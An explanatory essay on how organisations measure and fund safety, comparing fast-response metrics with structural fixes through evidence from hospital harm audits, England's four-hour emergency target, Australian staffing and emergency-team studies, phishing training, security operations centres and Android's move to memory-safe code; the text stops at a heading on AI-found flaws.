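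Investigators from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) looked for harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 harmful events and asked the hospitals which ones their systems had picked up. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals had missed about half. In 46% of the missed cases, staff didn't consider the event to be harm and often explained it as a known complication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

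The Inspector General's office had done similar work before, reporting in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harmful events. It also found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008, against 25% in October 2018. At face value, hospitals would have recorded harm to about 38 of every 1,000 patients in the earlier period and about 128 in the later one, so recorded harm would have more than tripled while actual harm fell slightly. This calculation is rough, because it treats events and patients as interchangeable and the two studies may have defined a recorded event differently. But a board that relied on the count of recorded harm could have concluded that its hospital was becoming far more dangerous.

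Macrae says that in health care "we collect too much and do too little". If he is right, attention has drifted toward counting incidents and away from fixing their causes. He relies on expert judgement, not budgets or staffing records. The Inspector General's findings partly fit his claim. Of 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17, and fewer still led to improvements. Those improvements included staff training and closer monitoring for similar events, neither of which is structural.

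### Why investigators propose weak actions

Hospital investigators may have little choice in what they recommend. The teams Kellogg and colleagues studied met in person once or twice and had 30–60 days to finish, and those in Hong Kong had eight weeks. That is enough time to arrange a lecture but not to design and test new equipment. Many investigators also lack the relevant training. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, and Kwok and colleagues noticed that when a panel blamed staff behaviour, it generally recommended retraining or sharing the incident at a meeting. Bowditch and colleagues cite research suggesting that investigators may doubt whether anyone will carry out their recommendations, and that managers struggle to endorse them on tight budgets.

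Better training and more independence don't seem to be enough. England set up a national body in 2016, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, whose investigators are independent of hospitals and draw on methods from aviation and rail. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, rated 39 of its recommendations from 2021 and 2022. They classed 36 as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. (The paper describes a sample of 22 reports, but its table lists 11, which account for all 39 recommendations.)

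This comparison is somewhat unfair to the national investigators, because they addressed their recommendations mainly to regulators and professional bodies, which write guidance rather than buy equipment for wards. A recommendation to update guidance ranks as weak even if the new guidance leads every hospital to replace a dangerous device. Peerally and colleagues accept that national policy could lead to stronger local action, but their interviews suggest this is far from straightforward.

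The interviews also give some direct evidence of why strong recommendations fail. The body could not enforce its recommendations, and its investigators said they softened them because recipients had called them "unachievable". One recipient complained that the investigators had not "demonstrated the business case" or measured the scale of the problem and the cost of solving it. Structural work seems to have lost support here partly because nobody had quantified the case for it, as the theory of drift predicts. But interviewees also blamed a lack of money and political will, and said that recommendations did better if they were politically prominent or already in an organisation's plans.

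### Does the ranking hold in hospitals?

The audits grade actions by type, so their results matter only if strong actions prevent more harm than weak ones. There is little evidence for this in hospitals. Kellogg and colleagues noted in 2017 that no trials had tested whether root cause analysis or the solutions it produces are effective. They pointed to earlier work in which frontline staff and safety experts helped judge which kinds of solution were effective and lasting. Technology ranked near the top and counselling near the bottom. This is useful expert opinion, but many of the experts presumably already knew the engineering hierarchy and may have been influenced by it.

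Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations and found none with comprehensive data on whether similar incidents happened again. In one of the studies, local managers judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made things worse. These ratings are weak evidence against the view that most corrective actions achieve little, because the managers had good reason to rate their own hospital's changes kindly and couldn't easily tell whether a rare event had become rarer.

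A weak action is sometimes plainly sensible. After one patient suffered neurological damage from an air bubble in the bloodstream, a team in Kellogg and colleagues' study proposed reviewing the treatment with staff every year. Better equipment might prevent some air bubbles, but doctors still need to know how to treat the rest. In the sponge case, by contrast, the staff already had a counting policy, so they would probably have learned nothing new from a reminder.

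Cost can also justify a weak action, because most investigations start from one event that may never happen again. Suppose retraining costs $2,000 and prevents 5% of future cases, while a redesign costs $200,000 and prevents 90%. Retraining prevents more harm per dollar but leaves nearly all the risk in place. The redesign costs $198,000 more and prevents another 85% of cases, so it is worth buying if the expected harm over its lifetime exceeds about $233,000. The harm probably exceeds that amount for a drug error that happens every month in a large hospital, but probably not for a freak accident.

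Hospitals rarely have the figures they would need to make this comparison. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only the strength of recommendations, not their feasibility or results. Hospitals also lack a good substitute for such figures. In *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, Bos, van der Laan and Dongelmans (2020) searched for a validated, easy-to-use way to decide which recommendations to carry out first. They found 11 methods, but none met all their criteria.

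## Trials and natural experiments: what happens when a target or a structural change is introduced

Audits can show which changes hospitals choose, but measuring a change's effects requires comparing people or places that had it with others that did not. Trials give the best comparisons because researchers decide at random who gets the change, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In a natural experiment, a government or employer makes the change for its own reasons, and researchers look for a fair comparison afterwards. Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment on drift, which would spend the same money on faster response in some places and on structural fixes in others. But good studies have tested some of these measures separately.

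### England's four-hour target

In 2000 the British government announced that patients in England should spend no more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. The target measures only how quickly hospitals respond. The clock starts when patients arrive and stops when they go home, move to a ward or leave for another hospital. Hospitals had to meet the limit for 98% of patients from December 2004, and for 95% from November 2010. Managers who kept missing it could lose their jobs.

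Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the early years of this target and others like it, a system they call "targets and terror". In official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had seen 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen in that time. Some patients may have misjudged the time. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though not to the level that hospitals reported.

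Hospitals also found ways to meet the emergency targets without improving care. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which made those ambulances unavailable for other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to give patients who needed admission a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. Departures from the emergency department also peaked at the four-hour limit, which Bevan and Hood count as gaming.

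Some of these responses are worse than others. Extra staff shorten waits while they are there, but renaming a trolley does not help the patient on it. Cancelling operations is an example of the multitask problem. The worst case of this problem came from a different target. One major hospital met its target for first appointments with an eye specialist by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

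England's waits for planned operations can be compared with those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but did not publish hospital ratings or punish managers in the same way. According to official figures, almost nobody on an English waiting list in March 2003 had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Gaming is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. Spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three.

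The government never audited the figures systematically, so in Bevan and Hood's view nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much worse care had become where there were no targets.

### Did the target save lives?

Deaths are much harder to manipulate than waiting times. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) linked death records to 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The study appeared in a journal in 2023 with the same main results.

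Gruber and colleagues had no comparison group, since the target covered the whole of England, and no systematic records of waits from before it began. They used bunching, a method from tax research that estimates the effect of a threshold from the pile-up of cases next to it. A graph of how long patients spent in the department shows a large spike just before 240 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed the target made no difference, and used it to estimate what the part between would have looked like without the target. The gap between the curve and the real figures shows how many patients left before four hours because of the target. The target cut time in the department by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that middle range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

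Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to before the four-hour mark raises the death rate there even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. The death rate to expect in that case is

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left by then anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients who would have stayed longer)

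where ρ is the share who would have left by then anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 70% and the two death rates are 2.5% and 3.8%. The expected rate is then 2.9%, and if the real rate is 2.5%, the target has prevented four deaths per 1,000 patients.

The real results were close to this. The intervals here follow from the standard errors that Gruber and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Expected without the target's effect | Change | 95% interval |
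|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 2.9% | −14% | −18% to −10% |
| Death within 90 days | 4.8% | −8% | −12% to −4% |
| Death within a year | 9.0% | −3% | −6% to about 0% |
| Admission to a ward | 37.9% | +12% | +8% to +17% |
| Hospital costs over 30 days | $2,607 | +5% | +2% to +8% |

The effect seems to fade over the year mainly because more patients die of other things as time passes. In absolute terms, the target prevented about 4.0 deaths per 1,000 patients in the first month and about 2.8 over the year. Perhaps seven in ten of the people it saved were still alive a year later, but the one-year figure is so uncertain that the true number could be close to zero.

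Staff distorted care to meet the target by admitting more people to wards. These extra patients received little treatment there, which suggests that many were admitted to meet the time limit. Gruber and colleagues estimate the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, if each person saved lived one more year. That is well below the usual US benchmark of about $100,000 and slightly above the British one.

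The method assumes that staff did not choose whom to hurry in a way that affects the death rate. If they hurried the healthier patients, the target would seem to save lives when it had only moved healthy people from one side of the limit to the other. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption using facts about patients that the target could not have changed. The hurried patients were about the expected age, and their record of past illness was slightly worse than expected, which would make the target look less effective than it was. Staff also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any time.

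A 14% fall in deaths is still large for waits that were only 21 minutes shorter. A later study of more than five million patients in England allows a rough check. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving, or 12 per 1,000, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. If that harm built up evenly over about three hours past the limit, 21 minutes would account for between one and two deaths per 1,000, less than half of what Gruber and colleagues found. The two groups of patients differ and harm may not build up evenly, so this doesn't refute the larger estimate. But it seems more likely that the target saved lives than that it saved as many as 17,800 a year, their figure for 2012–13.

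Bevan and Hood interpret the spike at four hours as a sign of gaming, while Gruber and colleagues interpret it as a sign that staff moved patients through faster. The spike alone doesn't show which is right, but the fall in deaths suggests that much of the hurry was real and useful. The two studies also cover different periods. Bevan and Hood's evidence of manipulation is from the first few years, and hospitals may have become more honest, or better organised, by 2011.

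Neither study gives a full account of the harm. Gruber and colleagues' records begin when a patient enters the department, so they would miss harm to patients waiting in ambulances outside or those whose operations the hospital cancelled. Gruber and colleagues also assume that the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours. They support this assumption with several tests, including one showing that a queue of patients close to the time limit did not noticeably delay new arrivals with simpler problems.

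Still, this is the best evidence against distrusting response metrics in general. The target was crude, the penalties were harsh, and staff gamed it in ways that critics had predicted, but it probably saved thousands of lives. Neither study examines whether hospitals would have saved more lives by spending the same money on preventing illness or injury.

### Emergency teams in Australian hospitals

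Hospitals can also try to respond faster to patients who deteriorate after admission. A medical emergency team is a group with intensive-care skills that ward staff can call when a patient shows warning signs, before the heart stops. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to carry on as usual. They then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care for six months.

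Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). A hospital that judged its team by the number of calls would have considered it very successful without good evidence that it prevented these events.

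The trial is weaker evidence that the teams don't work. Judging from the p-value, its result is roughly compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in harm to a 30% increase. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists several other explanations that the MERIT investigators offered. Hospitals may have introduced the teams badly or had too little time to get used to them, and in the comparison hospitals the existing cardiac arrest teams often did much the same job. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in the two groups combined, so something else was also improving care.

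The most useful finding may be that staff had called the medical emergency team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. The commentary *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes* suggests that more frequent checks or better monitoring might identify more of the patients who could benefit. If so, the hospitals had improved the response when the main problem was that staff often didn't call for it.

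### Nurse-to-patient ratios in Queensland

From July 2016, a law in the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to staff their ordinary adult medical and surgical wards with an average of at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that the law did not cover, using records of about 232,000 patients from before the change and 257,000 from two years after.

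The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios (95% interval 5% to 16%). In the other hospitals they rose by 7%, which could be chance. Anything that affected all of Queensland's hospitals should appear in both changes, so the difference between them is what matters. Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives about 0.83, so the odds of death in the hospitals with ratios were about 17% lower than if they had changed as they did in the comparison group. A rough 95% interval for this reduction, treating the two groups as independent, is 7% to 26%.

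Patients also left hospital sooner, and shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021) estimated in *RN4CAST Australia* that 145 deaths were avoided.

The state chose which hospitals the law would cover, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Part of the 17% estimate also comes from a slight rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals. If that rise was a fluke, the true effect is nearer 11%. The staffing figures come from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the change and 27% after it, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for a reliable measure. Among those hospitals, each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%. Queensland's health department, which introduced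 the ratios, helped pay for the research.

*Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, a study of 626,313 admissions in England, found an association in the same direction. For each of the first five days of a patient's stay on which the ward had fewer registered nurses than its average, the risk of death was 8% higher. Some of that 8% may have other causes, because wards may be short of nurses on days when other things are also going wrong.

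It's debatable whether a staffing ratio is a structural fix. It changes how a ward works every day, and no one has to remember to apply it during an emergency. But it still relies on nurses paying attention, so safety engineers would probably rank it low in the hierarchy of controls, along with job rotation and rest breaks. Before the law, nearly a third of Queensland's nurses said they didn't have enough staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. If the ratios saved lives by giving nurses time to notice these signs, they provided the better detection that the MERIT hospitals seem to have lacked.

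The ratio is also very easy to count, since an inspector with no medical training can check whether a ward has one nurse for every four patients. Hospitals had to hire nurses to comply, so a countable target doesn't have to work against structural change. A government can set a numerical target for the change it wants, at least when the change is as visible as staffing. That would be harder for the redesign of a pump or a pipe.

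### Phishing training

Security training is also easy for organisations to count. A phishing attack uses a deceptive email to get the reader to click a link that may steal a password or install harmful software. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a web page on how to spot them. The employer can then report how many people clicked and how many completed their training.

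Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre, over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned staff to five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. Four groups got different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth got only an error message.

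Trained staff clicked slightly less often, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for which emails people received, their odds of clicking were about 10% lower (95% interval 5% to 14%). The trial was large enough that this benefit is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

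A small reduction in clicks also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker may need only one person to click. Suppose an attacker writes to 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 82%. Not every click leads to a breach, but the same reasoning applies to the clicks that do.

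The medical centre also required staff to take a yearly course on computer security, and in an average month about 84% were up to date with it. How recently people had taken the course made no clear difference to how often they clicked. The course may still have been useful, since its effects might have lasted longer than a year and there was no comparison group that had never taken it. But the share of staff who were up to date, which is the kind of figure an employer would show an auditor, did not indicate how well they resisted these emails.

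People mostly ignored the training pages that appeared after a click. More than half of the visits lasted 10 seconds or less, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among staff who got a fixed page of advice instead, those who completed more pages were more likely to click later. Ho and colleagues suspect that the content may be partly to blame. The pattern could also arise because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several pages.

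An employer that tracked its click rate without a comparison group could easily have been misled, because replacing the vacation email with the password email would have cut the rate by more than 90% without making anyone safer. Ho and colleagues found that training achieved little, but they didn't compare it with technical changes, such as login systems that make a stolen password useless, so the trial doesn't show whether these would have achieved more.

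### Who rewards prevention?

Hospitals and disaster agencies answer to governments, which answer to voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether US voters reward prevention by comparing county results in presidential elections with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage.

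If both findings are right, politicians have a reason to spend too little on preparedness, and the high return suggests that they do. The $15 estimate is uncertain because governments don't hand out preparedness money at random, and counties that apply for it may be better run in other ways. A few very large disasters can also skew the estimate. But even if it is five times the true figure, a dollar spent on preparedness would still save $3.

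The result about votes has other possible explanations. Governments spend much less on preparedness than on relief, so any effect of preparedness spending on votes would be harder to detect. Relief also often pays people directly, and voters might be grateful for the money rather than for a fast response.

Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, question whether voters must be short-sighted to favor relief over prevention. In their formal model, voters are rational but can't easily tell whether spending on prevention was necessary or served the officials who approved it, whereas the need for relief after a flood is obvious. Voters may therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of prevention, and politicians will spend too little on it even though nobody is making a mistake. A company board that can't judge its engineers' requests is in a similar position. If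 Gailmard and Patty are right, telling people that prevention pays won't help much unless they can also check that a particular project was worth the money.

### When a response target works

The four-hour target probably worked largely because delays were killing people. About 70% of the reduction in deaths came from diseases of the heart and circulation, the lungs and the digestive system, which include many conditions that need quick treatment. Cancer deaths did not fall significantly, which fits this explanation, because an hour's wait in an emergency department rarely changes the outcome for someone with cancer.

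Gruber and colleagues also checked whether the extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, had saved lives. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Deaths also fell most for the types of illness for which waits fell most. The units are inconsistent in the working paper's description of how strong this relationship is, so the direction of the relationship is more informative than its size. By contrast, most delays in answering hospital alarms do no harm, because few alarms require action.

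A target is also safer if the recorded waiting times are hard to manipulate. Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digit of each recorded time. The digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common in accurate records, but staff who invent times tend to favor some digits. They estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1% of the times. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. The fine was then $300 for each patient over the limit, about twice what a hospital earned from an average emergency patient. Managers would therefore have had good reason to alter the records if it had been easy.

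Ambulance services had a target that was easier to manipulate. They had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and Bevan and Hood report that a third of services had "corrected" some of their response times to get under the limit. Services disagreed about when the clock started. They also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some patients in urgent need waited longer because less serious cases fell into the category with the target. Computer-security teams face a similar difficulty when they report how fast they detect attacks, since they often have to estimate when an attack began.

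Staff also need to be able to change how they work, or a target will only make them hurry. English hospitals installed computer systems that tracked each patient's wait and warned doctors as the limit approached, and most hired people to monitor waiting times. Of the time saved, 48% came from starting treatment sooner and 45% from finishing it sooner. Staff did not give patients significantly fewer treatments, and they ordered slightly more tests, so they don't seem to have saved time by skipping care.

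The evidence for this last condition is the weakest, because Gruber and colleagues estimated what would happen if the target disappeared but the staff and computers stayed. Their 14% estimate therefore excludes any effect the reorganisation had on its own, and it may not apply to a hospital that faces the same target without the means to reorganise. The MERIT hospitals had a new team available, but ward staff usually didn't call it for the patients who went on to need intensive care, so a target for how fast the team arrived would not have helped those patients.

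## Surveys and operating records: how organisations pay for and measure computer security

Most of the evidence so far is about what organisations measure and which fixes they choose, and very little is about money. Computer security is a partial exception, because researchers survey its budgets every year. The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, covers 587 chief information security officers, the executives who run computer-security departments. On average, 39% of their budgets went to staff, 29% to software and 12% to outsourcing. Security operations, the work of detecting and responding to attacks, took 16% of the software spending and was the largest category for both software and staff.

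These figures don't prove drift. Sixteen per cent of the software money is less than 5% of the whole budget, and software for securing the applications and products that companies build took 15% of the software money. The categories also mix response with structural work. Endpoint security, at 12%, pays for programs on laptops and servers that block some malicious software automatically and raise an alarm about the rest. Identity management pays for login systems that make a stolen password useless, but also for tools that flag suspicious logins. When one product covered several functions, IANS divided its cost equally among them, so the split between categories is partly guesswork.

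Much structural work doesn't appear in a security budget. When programmers rewrite part of a product so that it can't contain a certain kind of flaw, their salaries usually come from the engineering budget. A company could double this work without changing any of the budget shares in the survey.

The plans that security chiefs report are mild evidence against drift. Those with growing budgets most often put the extra money into cloud security and identity management, ahead of automating security operations. In a newer survey by RH-ISAC, a security group for retail and hospitality companies, vulnerability management and "zero trust" topped the list of planned initiatives, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. Zero trust is a design in which systems check every request, even one from inside the company's network. It is largely structural, because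 it limits what an intruder can reach whether or not anyone has noticed the intrusion. But planned initiatives may not be funded, and neither survey tracked the split between response and structural work over time.

### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. AI developers now monitor their own models in a similar way. The team first decides which logs to collect. Logs are computer records of logins, file transfers and other events. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's guide to building such a team suggests choosing logs with attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take.

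Software then compares the logs with detection rules and raises an alert when something matches. An analyst decides whether the alert is a false positive or needs investigation. If an attack is under way, the team contains it, for instance by disconnecting a laptop from the network. Connecting events is often the hard part. In an example from Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026), a failed login from an odd location means little by itself, but looks like an attack when it is followed by a change of privileges and a large file transfer.

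Some analysts also hunt, which means searching the logs for attacks that no rule has caught. Cyberrey cites a 2026 survey, with 444 responses, by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. When asked what most often triggers a response, 86% named alerts from endpoints, 78% named alerts from the central log system and 63% named evidence from hunting.

Organisations usually measure this work by how long it takes on average. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends tracking how long a team takes to look at an alert, to decide whether it is malicious and to act. ITWeb Security Summit's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Kaspersky, which found that organisations judge these teams mainly by mean time to detect and mean time to respond, and give less weight to false positives and cost per incident. But Cyberrey believes that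 most teams still judge themselves by counting incidents. Both companies have services to sell, and neither describes a measure of how many attacks the organisation made impossible.

Structural work can still improve the response times. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends monitoring a team's workload with Kingman's equation, which estimates the average wait in a queue:

wait ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2] × τ

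Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, τ is the average time to handle an alert, and cₐ and cₛ measure how irregular the arrivals and handling times are. The first factor is 2.3 when the team is 70% busy and 9 when it is 90% busy. If a team at 90% removed the causes of 22% of its alerts, it would be 70% busy and the average wait would fall by about three-quarters. A manager who cares only about response time therefore has a reason to correct bad detection rules and faulty systems, provided someone can spare the time.

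### Metrics that make detection worse

In April 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a post that many of the numbers security operations centres (SOCs) report do active harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he thinks organisations choose such numbers because they are easy to express to people who aren't security specialists. Steelwise's *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC* gives the post's title as *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?*

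Chismon objects to four measures. If managers track how many tickets analysts process or how quickly they close them, analysts have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating. If managers count detection rules, analysts write more of them, and poor rules produce more false alarms. If managers track log volume, the team may fill its storage with data that doesn't help detect anything. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* adds that this can reduce how long the team keeps useful data.

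Chismon argues from incentives and experience, and doesn't measure how much detection suffers. His arguments are convincing for ticket counts, because an analyst can close a ticket in seconds and a manager can't easily tell a hasty dismissal from a correct one. He thinks managers can still use these counts to follow the health of the service from week to week, but shouldn't report them outside the team, or arguably even to the analysts. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice not to reward a measure when doing so would distort the work.

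Chismon nevertheless endorses time to detect and time to respond, which he calls the only reportable metrics that show a centre is working. Real attacks that get past an organisation's other defences should be rare, so he recommends testing the team with simulated ones. A red team attacks covertly, as a real intruder would, while a purple team works openly with the defenders and can use the time this saves to try more routes of attack. Simulation also removes the need to estimate when an attack began, because the testers know when they started.

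Detecting a few simulated attacks proves little, just as a few years without a disaster prove little. If a centre detects all of five attacks, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, but if it detects all of 60, the rate is probably above 95%. This favours purple teams, although 60 variations on one technique would provide much less assurance than the calculation implies.

Even when it is reported honestly, the average time to detect an attack can rise after a structural improvement. Suppose a centre detects 90 simple attacks a year in an hour each and ten sophisticated ones in 50 hours each, for an average of 5.9 hours. The company then changes its login system so that the simple attacks no longer work. It now has a tenth as many attacks, and its analysts are as fast as before, but its average time to detect has risen to 50 hours. Repeating the same set of simulated attacks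 would avoid this, because the mix would stay constant.

Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* argues against looking for a single best number. The research firm recommends reading each metric alongside a related one, such as the accuracy of detections alongside the time they take. That would catch a team that had become faster by raising more false alarms. It would not help a board choose between a faster team and a safer login system. Neither would Chismon's metric, which he proposes for judging the security operations centre, not the whole security programme.

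The centre can also contribute to structural work. Chismon thinks the most effective thing analysts do is form a theory about how someone might attack and then look for evidence of it. They often find no attacker, but they produce a better understanding of the technique, new alerts and suggestions for "hardening", which means changing systems so that the technique no longer works. A manager who counted only the attackers caught would see most of these searches as failures.

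### Assuming that some attacks will succeed

Many security specialists would spend heavily on response because they assume that some attackers will get in. Someone will click on a phishing email, as the trial at the Californian medical centre suggests, and some attackers will use flaws that the defenders haven't had a chance to fix. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on or before the day the flaw was published, when few organisations could have installed a patch. The figure for 2025 was 29%.

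The NCSC makes a related case for hunting in *Why threat hunting should matter to every board* (2026), which says that monitoring alone cannot detect every threat. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wants organisations to record more of what happens in their systems, because "you can't hunt what you can't see" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC*). He says British organisations vary significantly in how well they do this.

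This is a good argument for having a capable response team, and it is stronger in computer security than in most industries because attackers adapt to the defences they meet. But the figures on early attacks are evidence against relying on patches more than against structural fixes in general. A change that prevents a whole class of flaws also prevents the undiscovered ones. A company that expects intruders can also divide its network so that one stolen password gives access to very little, which limits the harm even if the response team is slow.

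### Memory safety at Android

The best record of a structural fix in computer security comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Programs written in the languages C and C++ manage the computer's memory directly, so a programming mistake can make them write past the end of the space reserved for some data or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers can often exploit these memory-safety flaws to take control of a program. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after its release, and the finished program checks that it stays within the space reserved for its data.

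Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Until 2021, the share had stayed above 70%, the level Google treats as standard for the industry.

The share of flaws that involve memory safety can fall because other kinds become more common. If there had been 76 memory-safety flaws and 24 others in 2019, and the first number had stayed the same, the others would have had to increase tenfold to bring the share down to 24%. That seems unlikely, and Google describes the decline in the number of memory-safety flaws as exponential.

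Google did this mostly without rewriting old code. Old code gets safer with age because programmers gradually find and repair its flaws, while new code keeps adding them. Suppose a system contains 1,000 memory-safety flaws, and each year people repair a quarter of them and new code adds 250. The total stays at 1,000. The company could double the rate of repair to half the flaws each year, or write all new code in a language that adds none.

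| End of year | Flaws left with faster repair | Repairs that year | Flaws left with safe new code | Repairs that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 500 | 750 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 375 | 563 | 188 |
| 5 | 516 | 266 | 237 | 79 |

After one year the two policies leave the system equally safe, but the repair team has twice as many repairs to report. Faster repair can never bring the total below 500, because new code keeps adding flaws to replace the ones people fix. Writing new code in the safe language stops adding that class of flaw, so the total falls steadily toward zero. A manager who judged both policies by the number of repairs would choose faster repair every year, even though the safe language does better from the second year.

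Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found one in roughly five million lines of Rust. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but even if it contained another ten, its flaw rate would be about 450 times lower.

Google caught that one flaw before release. Attackers couldn't have exploited it anyway, because of a separate protection that surrounds blocks of memory with guard pages a program may not touch. The guard pages also turned a silent error into a visible crash, though the crash report didn't make the cause clear, which slowed the response. About 4% of the Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets the programmer do things the compiler can't check. So Google still needs other defences, including fast patching.

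The change also improved numbers that managers already watched. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and colleagues spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but it didn't assign the languages at random, so some of the advantage may come from the kinds of component that teams chose to write in Rust. Vander Stoep gives no cost for retraining programmers and building new tools. Still, Android shows that structural work can produce countable results. Google could count flaws by type because there were enough of them each year, but explosions are usually too rare to measure this way.

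Rust does not prevent many other kinds of flaw. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 new vulnerabilities worldwide in 2025, of which roughly 10,000 belonged to three old classes. One of these is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in an ordinary text field. Well-designed programming tools can prevent many of these flaws too, by keeping commands separate from data. Programmers have known about the flaws for decades but still do not use such tools everywhere.

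### AI-found flaws in 2026

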